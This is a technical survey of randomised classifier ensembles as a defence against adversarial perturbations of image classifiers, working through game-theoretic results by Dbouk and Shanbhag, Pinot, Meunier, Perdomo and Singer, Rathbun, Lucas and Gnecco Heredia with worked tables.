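The argument uses only the nesting, so it applies to any ensemble whose members' vulnerability regions are nested at every input. One example is an ensemble whose members apply different thresholds to the same score. These members can disagree on a large share of the data, but drawing one at random still gains no robustness.

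### Two members: draw evenly or not at all

With two members, the theorem settles which probabilities are best. Write η₁ and η₂ for the members' adversarial risks, and α for the probability of drawing f₁. Of the five types of input that Dbouk and Shanbhag distinguish, only the matching-pennies type, with share p₁, has a gap. The attacker goes after the more probable member at these inputs, so the gap is the probability of the other one, and the risk of the draw is

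R(α) = αη₁ + (1 − α)η₂ − p₁ · min(α, 1 − α)

Suppose the risks are 0.50 and 0.54. The table gives the risk of the draw when 10% of inputs are in a matching-pennies configuration and when 3% are.

| Probability of drawing f₁ | p₁ = 10% | p₁ = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (always f₂) | 0.540 | 0.540 |
| 0.25 | 0.505 | 0.523 |
| 0.50 | 0.470 | 0.505 |
| 0.75 | 0.485 | 0.503 |
| 1 (always f₁) | 0.500 | 0.500 |

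With 10%, the even draw is best, with a risk of 0.47. The average of the two risks is 0.52, and the expected gap lowers it by half of 10%, or 0.05. With 3%, the gap lowers it by only 0.015, so the even draw has a risk of 0.505 and f₁ alone is better.

Between 0 and 1/2, and again between 1/2 and 1, the risk changes at a constant rate as α grows. A function made of two straight pieces has its minimum at one of the ends or where the pieces meet. Up to α = 1/2, moving probability from f₂ to f₁ changes the risk at the rate η₁ − η₂ − p₁, and beyond 1/2 at the rate η₁ − η₂ + p₁. The risk falls and then rises exactly when p₁ is larger than the difference between the two risks. Dbouk and Shanbhag's theorem follows:

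- If p₁ > |η₁ − η₂|, the even draw is the only best choice, and its risk is (η₁ + η₂ − p₁)/2.
- Otherwise, using the more robust member alone is at least as good as any draw.

In the example, the break-even point is p₁ = 4%, where f₁ alone, the even draw and every weighting between them have the same risk of 0.50.

The defender only has to compare the even draw with the better member, without searching over other splits. Dbouk and Shanbhag acknowledge that this result may seem counter-intuitive, since one might expect the best draw to favour the better member slightly. But a small preference for f₁ gives the attacker a reason to target f₁ at every matching-pennies input, and the defender loses more there than it gains from the better average. A split of 0.9 to 0.1 therefore cannot be the unique optimum for boosted adversarial training, as Dbouk and Shanbhag report had been claimed. They add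 that Vorobeychik and Li found a similar rule in 2014 for a different problem, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct the defender's classifier by querying it.

The two members' risks alone set a lower limit on the risk of the random draw. The share p₁ cannot exceed the smaller risk, because both members are vulnerable at every matching-pennies input. The draw's risk therefore cannot fall below half the larger risk or the smaller risk, whichever is lower. For risks of 0.50 and 0.54 the limit is 0.27, which the draw could reach only if there were a matching-pennies configuration at every input where the attacker can fool f₁.

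The ideal members for a random draw therefore fail on the same inputs but under different perturbations. If they fail on separate inputs, the gap is zero at every input.

### Three members: ten candidates

For three members, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that at least one of ten choices is always optimal:

- each of the three members alone;
- an even draw between two members, for each of the three pairs;
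- one member with probability 1/2 and the other two with 1/4 each, which again gives three choices;
- an even draw among all three.

The reason is again that the risk is piecewise linear. Suppose the defender has fixed the order of the members' probabilities as α₁ ≥ α₂ ≥ α₃. At any input, the attacker compares the total probabilities of the groups that different perturbations fool. The ordering determines the result of every comparison except whether member 1 is more probable than members 2 and 3 together. The risk is therefore linear on each side of the line α₁ = α₂ + α₃, and it reaches its minimum at a corner of one of the two resulting triangles. The corners are (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Taking these corners for all six orderings of the members gives the ten choices.

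Each of the ten is the only best choice on the list for some arrangement of members and data. The surprising one is the uneven draw, for which Dbouk and Shanbhag use an arrangement with two kinds of input, each making up half of the data. For the first kind, one perturbation fools member 1 and a different one fools members 2 and 3 together. For the second, the attacker cannot fool member 1, and members 2 and 3 are in a matching-pennies configuration.

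Member 1 alone has a risk of 0.50, and so does an even draw among all three members. Drawing member 1 half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time gives a risk of 0.50 on the first half of the data and 0.25 on the other half, which lowers the overall risk to 0.375. Members 2 and 3 each have a risk of 1 on their own, so even members that the attacker can always fool may be useful in the right combination.

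### The limit for any number of members

Dbouk and Shanbhag also give limits for M members. Sort the members' adversarial risks in increasing order, η₁ ≤ η₂ ≤ … ≤ η_M. Then every random draw satisfies

min over k of ηₖ/k ≤ R(α) ≤ η_M

The upper limit is the guarantee from the previous section that a draw is never worse than its worst member. The lower limit takes a little more work, but it has a short explanation.

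If the members are ranked from most to least likely to be drawn, the defender can carry out any draw in two steps, by picking a number k at random and then drawing evenly among the first k members. For example, the draw with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 is the same as using the top member a quarter of the time and drawing evenly among all three the rest of the time.

Suppose that at every input the attacker targets the most probable member it can fool. Whenever at least one of the first k members is vulnerable, the target is among them, and the even draw picks it with probability 1/k. The share of inputs where at least one of these members is vulnerable is no smaller than the highest risk among them. That risk is at least ηₖ, because only k − 1 members come before ηₖ in the sorted order of risks. For each k, the attacker therefore succeeds with probability at least ηₖ/k, and the overall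 risk is at least the smallest of these values. An attacker who looks for perturbations that fool several members does at least as well.

If three members have risks of 0.50, 0.54 and 0.90, the values of ηₖ/k are 0.50, 0.27 and 0.30. No draw can have a risk below 0.27, and only an even draw between the two better members could reach it. If the third member's risk were 0.60, the limit would fall to 0.20. From this limit, Dbouk and Shanbhag derive the rule of thumb that, when an ensemble is built one member at a time, member m + 1 should have at most 1 + 1/m times the risk of member m. The second member may have up to twice the risk of the first, the third up to 1.5 times that of the second, and the fifth up to 1.25 times that of the fourth.

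The members' separate risks alone cannot give tighter limits. The lower limit is very optimistic because it assumes that no perturbation ever fools two members at once. Five members with a risk of 0.54 each have a lower limit of 0.108, but if they always fail together, the actual risk is 0.54. A defender can use the individual risks to identify when a random draw cannot help, but not to predict how much it will help in other cases.

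### Finding the best probabilities

When an ensemble has more than three members, Dbouk and Shanbhag consider it impractical to list every candidate, so they compute the probabilities with an algorithm. They rely on R(α) being convex, which means that the risk at a point between two choices of probabilities is never above the straight line between their risks. Any local minimum is therefore also a global one.

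Their method is a projected subgradient method. A subgradient plays the role of a slope for functions that have corners. Starting from an even draw, each round has the following steps:

1. Attack the current ensemble at every training input, looking for the perturbation that fools the largest total probability of members.
2. For each member i, compute the share gᵢ of inputs at which this perturbation fools it. The current risk is the sum of αᵢgᵢ.
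3. Subtract a multiple of gᵢ from each αᵢ, with a multiplier that shrinks from round to round as a/t, where t is the number of the round.
4. Replace the result with the nearest set of valid probabilities, which are non-negative and add up to 1.

At the end, the algorithm returns the best probabilities from any round.

For the two members with risks of 0.50 and 0.54 and p₁ = 10%, suppose that f₁ currently has a probability of 0.75. The attacker targets f₁ at all the matching-pennies inputs, so g₁ = 0.50 and g₂ = 0.44. Member f₁ therefore loses more than f₂ in step 3, and with a multiplier of 1 its probability falls to 0.72. Once that probability is below 1/2, the attacker switches to f₂, the shares become 0.40 and 0.54, and the probability of f₁ rises again. Because the multiplier shrinks, the probability settles at 1/2.

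Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that the risk on the training data converges to the lowest possible value, provided that the attack in step 1 always finds the best perturbation. But their bound on the remaining error is weak for short runs. During training they run the algorithm for ten rounds at a time, and with five members the bound can then exceed 0.8 even with the best choice of a, although the risk is always between 0 and 1. The method may do much better than this in practice. If the ensemble is small and the defender can list the groups of members that one perturbation fools at each training input, standard software can find the best probabilities exactly by solving a linear programme.

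### Why one weak member spoils the benefit

Adding a weak member to a random draw raises the risk from zero to the probability of drawing that member at every input where the attacker can fool it and no other. The gap does not reduce the risk at these inputs. The weak member can help only at inputs where the others are vulnerable, and only if the perturbations that fool them do not fool it.

With two members, this condition quickly becomes hard to meet. If f₁ has a risk of 0.50 and f₂ a risk of 0.60, more than 10% of all inputs must be in a matching-pennies configuration before the draw beats f₁. If f₂ has a risk of 0.75, the share must exceed 25%, which is half of all the inputs where the attacker can fool f₁. If the attacker can always fool f₂, so that its risk is 1, the share would have to exceed 50%, which is impossible because p₁ cannot exceed 0.50. In general, if the second member has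 at least twice the risk of the first, a draw between the two cannot beat the first alone.

Adding many weak members lowers the limit a little. If one member has a risk of η₁ and all the others have a risk of 1, the lower limit on the ensemble's risk is the smaller of η₁ and 1/M, so the ensemble can beat the good member only if it has more than 1/η₁ members. This requires at least two weak members when the good one has a risk of 0.50, as in the three-member example above, and at least five when its risk is 0.20.

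Dbouk and Shanbhag found a weak member of this kind in an ensemble of five small image networks (MobileNetV1) for CIFAR-10. They trained the networks one after another with MRBoost, a method designed for deterministic ensembles. Under attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the members had robust accuracies of 46.2%, 44.5%, 42.0%, 39.4% and 33.4%. Drawing among all five with equal probability gave a robust accuracy of 48.05%. Their algorithm gave the fifth member a probability of zero and the others 1/4 each, which raised the robust accuracy to 48.91%.

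The theorem makes it possible to split this difference into its two parts:

| | Average risk of members | Expected gap | Risk of the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four members | 56.97% | 5.88 points | 51.09% |
| Five members | 58.89% | 6.94 points | 51.95% |

The fifth member added some variety, since the expected gap grew by about 1.1 points. But it also raised the average risk by 1.9 points, so the draw was almost 0.9 points worse. These gaps are estimated from attacks. If the attack on the ensemble misses more perturbations than the attacks on the single members do, the true gaps are smaller.

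The fifth network also satisfied the rule of thumb, since its risk was 1.10 times that of the fourth, below the permitted 1.25. Including it lowered the theoretical limit from 15.2% to 13.3%, but that limit assumes that the members share no vulnerabilities, and these networks evidently share many. Dbouk and Shanbhag's training method for randomised ensembles, BARRE, therefore includes each new member in the attack that generates its training examples, so that the member's own robustness does not collapse.

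## The case for drawing a classifier at random

An attacker who has studied a fixed classifier knows which perturbations will fool it, but this knowledge is less useful if the attacker cannot tell which of several classifiers will handle the input. Vorobeychik and Li had explored randomising the classifier by 2014. In *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016), Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues let the attacker randomise as well. Pinot and colleagues count that work among studies of restricted games, such as those in which each player has finitely many moves. In their own game, the defender can choose from infinitely many classifiers and the attacker from infinitely many ways of moving the data, so the classical equilibrium theorems do not apply.

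### An attacker who pays for perturbing

Pinot and colleagues make the following assumptions:

- There are two labels, +1 and −1, and examples of both occur in every part of the input space.
- The defender can use the sign of any continuous function as a classifier.
- The attacker knows the classifier and the data distribution, and can move each example by at most ε in a direction that depends on its true label.
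- The attacker pays a penalty for perturbing, with a weight λ strictly between 0 and 1.

The attacker's score is the error rate minus λ times a penalty. The penalty is either the share of examples the attacker moves (the mass penalty) or the average distance it moves them (the norm penalty). The mass penalty represents a limit on how many queries the attacker can send.

Without a penalty, the game can have a trivial equilibrium. Suppose the two classes form bell curves on a line, and the attacker pushes every point towards the decision boundary as far as the budget allows, including points that cannot reach it. The best boundary for the shifted data is still the old one, so neither player has a reason to change. This equilibrium exists only because the attacker loses nothing by making useless moves. Under the mass penalty, the attacker loses λ for each move and gains 1 for each error, so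 it moves exactly the correctly labelled examples that it can push across the boundary.

With either penalty, the game has no pure-strategy equilibrium, because no classifier is the best reply to the attack designed against it. The attacker moves every +1 example that lies within ε of the boundary, on the side where the classifier predicts +1, across the boundary. The −1 examples in this strip are already misclassified, so the attacker leaves them there. The strip then contains only −1 examples, and a defender who knows this would relabel it −1.

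The theorem does not rule out a fixed classifier with the lowest worst-case score. Pinot and colleagues also infer that an attack designed to work on any classifier always does strictly worse than one designed for a known classifier. The lack of an equilibrium is not enough to show this, because the inference also requires an optimal classifier and an optimal attack to exist.

### Adding the best reply to the current attack

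The second theorem shows how to improve on any fixed classifier f₁ by mixing it at random with a classifier f₂ that does best against the best attack on f₁. The mixture uses f₁ with probability α and f₂ otherwise, where α is below 1 but greater than both λ and 1 − λ. Under the mass penalty, the best attack on this mixture has a strictly lower score than the best attack on f₁ alone.

The proof uses a classifier f₂ that differs from f₁ only in the strip on the +1 side, where f₂ predicts −1. The table gives the attacker's best score per example for the relevant groups.

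| Examples | Score against f₁ | Score against the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Label −1, in the strip | 1 | α |
| Label −1, across the boundary but within reach of the strip | 1 − λ | α − λ |
| Label +1, in the strip | 1 − λ | 1 − λ |
| Label +1, behind the strip but within reach of it | 0 | 0 |

The defender gains 1 − α on each example in the first two rows and loses nothing in the others. In the last row, the attacker could push an example into the strip, where f₂ would mislabel it. This would gain the attacker 1 − α on average but incur a penalty of λ, which exceeds the gain because α > 1 − λ.

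The same condition keeps the gain per example below λ, so the guaranteed improvement shrinks to zero as the penalty does. At λ = 0, no value of α satisfies the condition. Pinot and colleagues prove a similar result for the norm penalty, in which f₂ gets a probability of less than λε. If λ and ε are both 0.5, that probability is below 0.25.

Attackers in this field usually face no penalty. If the boundary of f₁ is straight, the f₂ in the proof has the same boundary moved by ε. The two boundaries are parallel, so the matching penny gap is zero. Without a penalty, the mixture therefore cannot beat the better of the two classifiers, and its advantage in the table comes entirely from the penalty.

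A complete best reply also relabels the strip on the other side of the boundary, and this does create matching-pennies inputs. Classifier f₂ mislabels a +1 example in the +1 strip if it stays in place, and f₁ mislabels it if the attacker pushes it across the boundary. The budget is too small to push it past the −1 strip, where both would be wrong. If α is at least 1/2, the attacker's success rate on such examples falls from 1 to α. But the attacker succeeds with probability 1 − α on examples between ε and 2ε from the boundary, which were safe under f₁. For a straight boundary and an attacker who faces no penalty for perturbing examples, the mixture therefore beats f₁ exactly when f₁ correctly labels more data within ε of its boundary than between ε and 2ε. An undefended network's boundary is far from straight, but the network should meet this condition easily because nearly all its images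 are within ε of the boundary.

Pinot and colleagues illustrate the same trade-off with a handful of points. Eight attacks succeed against the original classifier. Shifting its boundary, as adversarial training would, prevents five of them but makes four new ones possible, which leaves seven. If the defender instead chooses at random between the original classifier and the best reply, with equal probability, two of the old attacks still always succeed, while the other six and three new ones succeed half the time. On average, 6.5 attacks then succeed. BAT, the defence they trained on real images, applies this method to two neural networks.

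### When both players randomise

The second theorem also assumes that the attacker does not randomise. Meunier and colleagues show that this does not weaken an attacker who already knows the mixture, because for each input, some single perturbation is as good as any random choice. Randomising helps an attacker who must choose a strategy before the defender does.

In Meunier and colleagues' version of the game, the defender picks a probability distribution over classifiers, and the attacker picks, for each input, a probability distribution over the points within ε of it. If the defender goes first, the attacker sees the mixture and responds to it. If the attacker goes first, the defender sees the attack and responds with the best classifier. Going second is never a disadvantage, so the risk is at least as high when the attacker goes second as when the defender does. Meunier and colleagues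 prove that the difference between the two risks, called the duality gap, is zero.

In the example with points on a line, a defender limited to one of the two classifiers has a risk of 1 if the attacker goes second and 3/4 if the attacker goes first, so the gap is 1/4. Drawing each classifier with equal probability closes the gap, giving a risk of 3/4 in either order. No other draw between these two classifiers can do better, because the coin-tossing attack causes a risk of 3/4 against each classifier.

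The proof does not need a penalty or data of both labels everywhere, and it allows any number of labels. The loss must be bounded and upper semicontinuous, meaning that it cannot jump upwards as the input moves slightly away from a point. With two labels and continuous scores, the error count meets this condition if a score of exactly zero counts as an error. Averages and limits of permitted attacks are also permitted, and the expected loss is linear in each player's probabilities, so a minimax theorem by Fan implies that the order of play does not affect the risk.

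An optimal attack always exists, but an optimal mixture may not, because with infinitely many classifiers the defender may approach the lowest risk without reaching it. For any positive tolerance, some mixture comes within that tolerance of the lowest risk, and together with the optimal attack it forms an approximate mixed equilibrium. If the list of classifiers is finite, an exact equilibrium exists.

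This is probably the best theoretical argument for randomising. A defender with the optimal mixture can publish the classifiers and their probabilities, and the attacker does no better than one who had to choose an attack without seeing them. The optimal mixture is also never worse than the best fixed classifier, since a fixed classifier is a mixture that gives one classifier a probability of 1. But the theorem does not show that the optimal mixture is strictly better, and Meunier and colleagues leave open exactly when the defender needs to randomise.

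### Learning the mixture

For a finite list of classifiers, Meunier and colleagues find good probabilities with a projected subgradient method similar to the one that Dbouk and Shanbhag used later. The attack in each round does not have to be perfect. If the error rates it produces are all within κ of those under the best attack, the best of T rounds with L classifiers has a risk no more than

2κ + 2√(L/T)

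above the optimum. With five classifiers, 8,000 rounds bring the second term down to 0.05. More rounds do nothing about the first term, so a weak attack limits how good the mixture can be.

Finding the best attack on a mixture is NP-hard even for linear members, so Meunier and colleagues also propose a smoother version. For each training input, it samples points in the ε-ball and computes the mixture's average loss at each. It then replaces the highest loss with

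τ · log(average of exp(loss/τ))

As τ shrinks, this expression approaches the highest loss among the sampled points. Because it is smooth, it allows faster methods whose error falls in proportion to 1/T² instead of 1/√T. However, the bound on the sampling error contains the factor exp(M/τ), where M is the largest possible loss. With M = 1, this factor is already about 22,000 at τ = 0.1. The image experiments used τ = 0.001 and replaced random sampling with short gradient attacks, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for them.

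To train the networks, the algorithm perturbs each batch of images to attack the whole mixture, then updates one randomly chosen network on the perturbed images. At intervals, it instead updates the probabilities of drawing each network. With a single network, this is ordinary adversarial training.

Meunier and colleagues first tested the approach on 1,000 points in the plane. Points labelled −1 form a cluster around the origin, and points labelled +1 form two clusters centred 3 units to either side. The team generated ten random linear classifiers, each with an error rate below 40%, and optimised the probabilities for drawing them. The mixture had a lower adversarial risk than the best single classifier at ℓ2 budgets above 2. At these budgets, the attacker can move the centres of neighbouring clusters to the same point, so even a good classifier must make many errors.

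On CIFAR-10, they trained mixtures of up to four medium-sized networks (ResNet18) for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The final test used a strong gradient attack adapted to mixtures, with 100 steps and five restarts. The mixtures beat a single adversarially trained network by more than 1% in robust accuracy, without losing accuracy on unperturbed images. Compared with the single network, training took about four times as long for a mixture of two networks, eight times for three and twelve times for four. They ran each setting only twice, kept the better run and acknowledge that precise conclusions are difficult. A gain this small is weak evidence for randomising, especially since the single network had much less computing time.

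A further run with five networks shows that measured robustness can depend on the attack. The mixture looked most robust at epoch 198 under a 20-step attack, but under the stronger attack its robust accuracy was 45.3% at that epoch, compared with 47.6% at epoch 101.

### The attacker's own mixture

An attacker who has to commit before seeing the defender's choice needs a good probability distribution over perturbations. Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, compute one for each input by looking for the distribution that makes even the best-performing classifier on a list err as often as possible. They use a method called multiplicative weights:

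1. Give all the classifiers equal weight.
2. Find the perturbation that fools the largest total weight.
3. Multiply the weight of each fooled classifier by 1 − β, where β is a fixed number between 0 and 1, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then attack with a perturbation picked at random from those found.

In the game with two classifiers and two perturbations, suppose β = 1/2 and the attacker picks δ₁ in the first round. This fools f₁, so the weights become 1/3 and 2/3. In the second round the attacker picks δ₂, which fools f₂ and makes the weights equal again. The perturbations keep alternating, so the final attack uses each half the time, which is optimal. The average weights, 5/12 and 7/12, also give the defender a mixture, and a smaller β brings them closer to an even split.

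The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of classifiers, but step 2 can take a lot of computation. With n classifiers and k labels, the input space divides into up to kⁿ regions in which no classifier changes its label. Five classifiers with three labels give up to 243 regions, and thirty give up to about 200 trillion. For linear classifiers, each region is convex, so standard methods can search it. Perdomo and Singer prove that the general problem is NP-hard. For neural networks, they use gradient steps on a smooth substitute, without a guarantee.

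They tested this on five standard ImageNet networks without adversarial training, using 100 images that all five labelled correctly and an ℓ2 budget of 0.8. The last column of the table shows the average accuracy when the best network is chosen separately for each image.

| Attack | Average accuracy of the five | Accuracy of the best network per image |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for one network | 70.2% | 99% |
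| Designed for the average of all five | 26.2% | 55% |
| One perturbation designed to fool as many as possible | 16.2% | 36% |
| Distribution over perturbations | 15.1% | 24.2% |

A random draw is a much weaker defence when the attacker targets the whole list. An even draw among the five networks would be right 70.2% of the time in the first row, but only about 16% of the time in the last row, where the attacker does this. Under that attack, no draw among these networks can be right more than 24.2% of the time, even if the defender adjusts the probabilities for each image.

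Randomising helps the attacker who commits first, lowering the best network's accuracy from 36% to 24.2%. The 36% also implies that one perturbation fooled all five networks on 64% of the images, so drawing a network at random could not have helped on those images.

### Solving a table of known attacks and defences

The game is much easier to solve if each player chooses from a short list. In *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) make a table with a row for each defence and a column for each attack. Each entry is the share of sample images that the defence still labels correctly under the attack. The defender looks for row probabilities that maximise the lowest weighted column average. This is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly, and its dual gives the attacker's best mixture.

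Suppose there are two defences and two attacks:

| | Attack a | Attack b |
|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 60% | 90% |
| Defence B | 80% | 40% |

Alone, defence A guarantees 60% and defence B guarantees 40%. Choosing A with probability 4/7 and B with probability 3/7 gives about 68.6% under either attack. The mixture does better because the two defences have different weaknesses.

Rathbun and colleagues found such differences among real defences, including random image transformations, adversarial training and unusual network types. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples made for one defence fooled another only 21.6% of the time on average. In their game, the defender can also choose small deterministic ensembles that combine several defences by voting or averaging probabilities, so the solution may randomise among ensembles.

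The mixture tested by Rathbun and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 63% on CIFAR-10, compared with 45% for the best single defence. On Tiny ImageNet, it reached 24.5%, compared with 11%. It also labelled 96.2% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly. However, they elsewhere list the best single CIFAR-10 defence at 52% under the strongest attack on that defence alone, which would reduce the gain from 18 points to 11.

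Their headline gains are much larger, at 37.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 45.65 points on Tiny ImageNet, but these include detectors. A detector lets the ensemble abstain when no label wins the vote, and abstaining under attack counts as a successful defense. With detectors, robust accuracy rose to 82.3% on CIFAR-10 and 57.4% on Tiny ImageNet, while accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images fell to 82.9%.

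The solution is optimal only against the attacks in the table. A new attack adds a column, which can lower the guaranteed accuracy but never raise it. The table also averages over images before the attacker chooses. Suppose the mixture misclassifies a fifth of the images under one attack and a different fifth under another. Each column shows 80% accuracy, but an attacker who picks the better attack for each image lowers accuracy to 60%. Adversarial risk is defined with this per-image choice, so the value of the table is an optimistic estimate of robust accuracy even when the attacker uses only the listed attacks.

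### An attacker who tries again

All these results concern the expected error of a single prediction. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), Lucas and colleagues object that attackers may be able to retry. As calculated earlier, an attacker with a 50% chance of success on each of five independent tries succeeds at least once about 97% of the time. If a fixed classifier withstands every perturbation within the budget at a given input, retrying there within that budget does not help the attacker.

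Letting the attacker retry can reverse the comparison between a random draw and a fixed classifier. In the earlier example, two members have risks of 0.50 and 0.54, and 10% of inputs are in a matching-pennies configuration. Suppose also that one perturbation fools both members on 35% of inputs, while the attacker can fool only f₁ on 5% and only f₂ on 9%. With an even draw, each try then has a one-half chance of success on 24% of inputs.

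| Independent tries per input | Risk of f₁ alone | Risk of the even draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 47% |
| 2 | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 50% | 58% |
| Unlimited | 50% | 59% |

Drawing a classifier at random loses its advantage once the attacker gets a second try. With unlimited tries, the attacker succeeds on every input where at least one member of the ensemble is vulnerable, so the random draw can be no more robust than the worst member.

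The defender could let a secret function of the input choose the member, so that the same input always gets the same label. An attacker would then gain nothing by resubmitting an identical image, but a tiny further change to the image would trigger a new draw. Limiting the number of tries or imposing a cost on each one is more reliable. If a try costs λ and a success is worth 1, an attacker with a success rate of one half needs two tries on average and earns 1 − 2λ, while an attacker facing a fixed classifier that can be fooled earns 1 − λ. Random drawing then doubles the average cost of a success and makes the attack unprofitable if λ is above 1/2.

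Expected error remains the right measure when each input gets only one prediction, as when an insurer classifies a photograph submitted once with a claim. It also suits an identity check that calls a guard after one failed attempt, and cases where the harm grows with the number of errors. For example, if choosing a spam filter's classifier at random halves the share of messages that get through, a sender has to send twice as many to reach the same number of people. But where an attacker can retry without penalty and needs only one success, a defender should instead look at the share of inputs at which the attacker can fool at least one member of the ensemble.

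## The case for one fixed classifier

An optimal mixture is never worse than the best single classifier in the set it draws from. But the defender can combine the members by a fixed rule, and the resulting classifier may lie outside that set. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that with two labels, some fixed rule does at least as well as the random draw for any members, data and perturbation budget. With three or more labels, such a rule may not exist.

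### From a draw to a threshold

Call the labels 0 and 1, and let h(x) be the probability that a randomised classifier returns label 1 at x. With only two labels, this number describes the classifier completely. For any α between 0 and 1, the threshold classifier h_α is the deterministic classifier that returns 1 where h(x) > α and 0 elsewhere. The theorem states that

R(h) ≥ ∫₀¹ R(h_α) dα ≥ inf over α of R(h_α)

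The integral is the average risk of the threshold classifiers with α uniform between 0 and 1. Their risks cannot all exceed the average, so at least one of the classifiers has risk no higher than R(h).

In a randomised ensemble, h takes only finitely many values, which makes the proof short. Suppose the true label is 0. Against a randomly drawn classifier, the attacker does best by moving the input to a point in the ε-ball where h is highest. If h equals s there, the drawn classifier errs with probability s. The attacker can fool the threshold classifier h_α exactly when h exceeds α somewhere in the ball, that is, when α is below s. A share s of all thresholds satisfies this condition, so the average error of the threshold classifiers at this input is also s.

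If the true label is 1, the attacker looks for the point in the ball where h takes its lowest value, t. At that point, the random draw is wrong with probability 1 − t. The attacker can fool h_α exactly when α is at least t, which is true for a fraction 1 − t of all thresholds. Averaging over the data shows that R(h) equals the integral, so the first relation is an equality for randomised ensembles.

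The matching penny gap also shows this. A defender who picks α uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and then uses h_α returns label 1 with probability h(x), as before. But threshold classifiers have nested decision regions, like the parallel boundaries discussed earlier, so their gap is zero and drawing among them is no better than using the best one. The original members may well have a positive gap, in which case the threshold classifiers' average risk is lower than the members' by exactly that gap.

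### Votes with a movable bar

For a randomised ensemble, h(x) is the total probability of the members that return 1. Each threshold classifier is therefore a weighted vote, which returns 1 when that total exceeds α. An ensemble of M members has at most 2ᴹ different threshold classifiers, and only M if the members are equally likely.

With three equally likely members, the bar can be one, two or three votes for label 1, and the risk of the draw is the average of the three votes' risks. In an earlier example, a majority vote had a risk of 30% and a uniform draw had a risk of 20%, because on each of three tenths of the data one perturbation fooled a different pair of members. Suppose that half of these inputs have label 1 and half have label 0. A bar of one vote is safe on the label-1 inputs, since no perturbation makes all three members return 0, but it fails on the label-0 inputs, so its risk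 is 15%. A bar of three votes is safe on the label-0 inputs but fails on the label-1 inputs, so its risk is also 15%. The average of 15%, 30% and 15% is 20%, which is the risk of the draw. By the theorem, some vote always has a risk no higher than the draw's, but it need not be the majority vote.

### Two members: either or both

With an even draw between two members, h(x) can only be 0, 1/2 or 1, which leaves two rules:

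- **Either:** return 1 if at least one member returns 1 (any α below 1/2).
- **Both:** return 1 only if both members return 1 (any α from 1/2 up to 1).

At a matching-pennies input with label 1, the attacker can make one member return 0 but not both at once, so the either rule is always right and the both rule always fails. At a matching-pennies input with label 0, the both rule is always right and the either rule always fails. Suppose that 6% of all inputs are matching-pennies inputs with label 1 and 2% are matching-pennies inputs with label 0. The table shows how much these inputs add to the risk.

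| Matching-pennies inputs | Share of data | Even draw | Either rule | Both rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label 1 | 6% | 3% | 0% | 6% |
| Label 0 | 2% | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| Total | 8% | 4% | 2% | 6% |

The random draw misclassifies half of each group. The "either" rule misclassifies the smaller group but classifies the larger one correctly. To choose a rule, the defender needs to know only which one has the lower overall risk, not the label of any particular input.

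The comparison also depends on the inputs where the attacker can fool only one member at a time. In the earlier example with member risks of 0.50 and 0.54, one perturbation fools both members on 35% of inputs, and every rule fails there. On another 24%, the attacker can fool at least one member but not both together. If three quarters of that 24% have label 1, the either rule has a risk of 41% and the both rule 53%, against 47% for the even draw. If the labels are evenly split, all three have a risk of 47%, but retries by the attacker raise the draw's risk and leave the fixed rules' risk unchanged.

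The difference is larger in Gnecco Heredia and colleagues' example with four points in the plane, where the best linear classifier has a risk of 1/3 and an even draw between two linear classifiers has a risk of 1/4. Only the point (0, 1) has the label +1. The both rule returns +1 only where the two classifiers' half-planes overlap, which is a wedge that opens upwards from its tip at (0, −0.95). The point (0, 1) is inside the wedge and the other three are outside it, all more than 1 away from its edges. An attacker with a budget of 1 therefore cannot change the both rule's output at any of the points, so the rule has a risk of 0. At a budget of 1.05, the draw is no better than one linear classifier, but the both rule has a risk of only 1/6, because (0, −2) is the only point the attacker can move into the wedge.

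### Noise on the input

The theorem also covers defences that add random noise η to the input before passing it to a fixed classifier f. Here h(x) is the probability that f(x + η) = 1. Randomised smoothing, a related method, turns this probability into a fixed label by returning the label f is most likely to give under the noise. With two labels, it returns 1 when h(x) > 1/2. The defender estimates h(x) by running f on many noisy copies of the input. The method is popular because researchers can certify a radius around x within which the smoothed label cannot change.

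Threshold classifiers generalise randomised smoothing by allowing a threshold α other than 1/2. For any noise defence with two labels, some threshold makes the smoothed classifier at least as robust as the noisy one. The usual threshold of 1/2 guarantees only that the smoothed classifier has at most twice the risk of the noisy one, for the same reason that a majority vote has at most twice the risk of a random pick.

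Suppose f returns 1 for positive numbers on a line and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.84 moves the threshold classifier's boundary from 0 to about σ. Adding the noise is therefore the same as choosing randomly among parallel boundaries, and the best of those boundaries is at least as robust as the random choice.

### Families in which drawing never helps

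The both rule in the four-point example is not a linear classifier, so a defender restricted to linear classifiers cannot use it, and the draw really does improve on what that defender has. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give a condition under which this cannot happen. Identify each classifier with its decision region, the set of points that it labels 1. If the union and the intersection of any two regions in the family also belong to the family, the best single classifier is at least as robust as any randomised ensemble of its members. (If the family has no best classifier, single classifiers can come as close as desired to the lowest risk of any ensemble.)

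This is because unions and intersections are enough to build every weighted vote. For three regions A, B and C, the majority vote returns 1 on (A ∩ B) ∪ (A ∩ C) ∪ (B ∩ C). For any weighted vote, the defender lists every group of members with enough weight to pass the threshold, intersects the regions within each group and takes the union of the results. The family therefore contains every weighted vote, and by the threshold theorem at least one of these votes is as good as the random draw or better.

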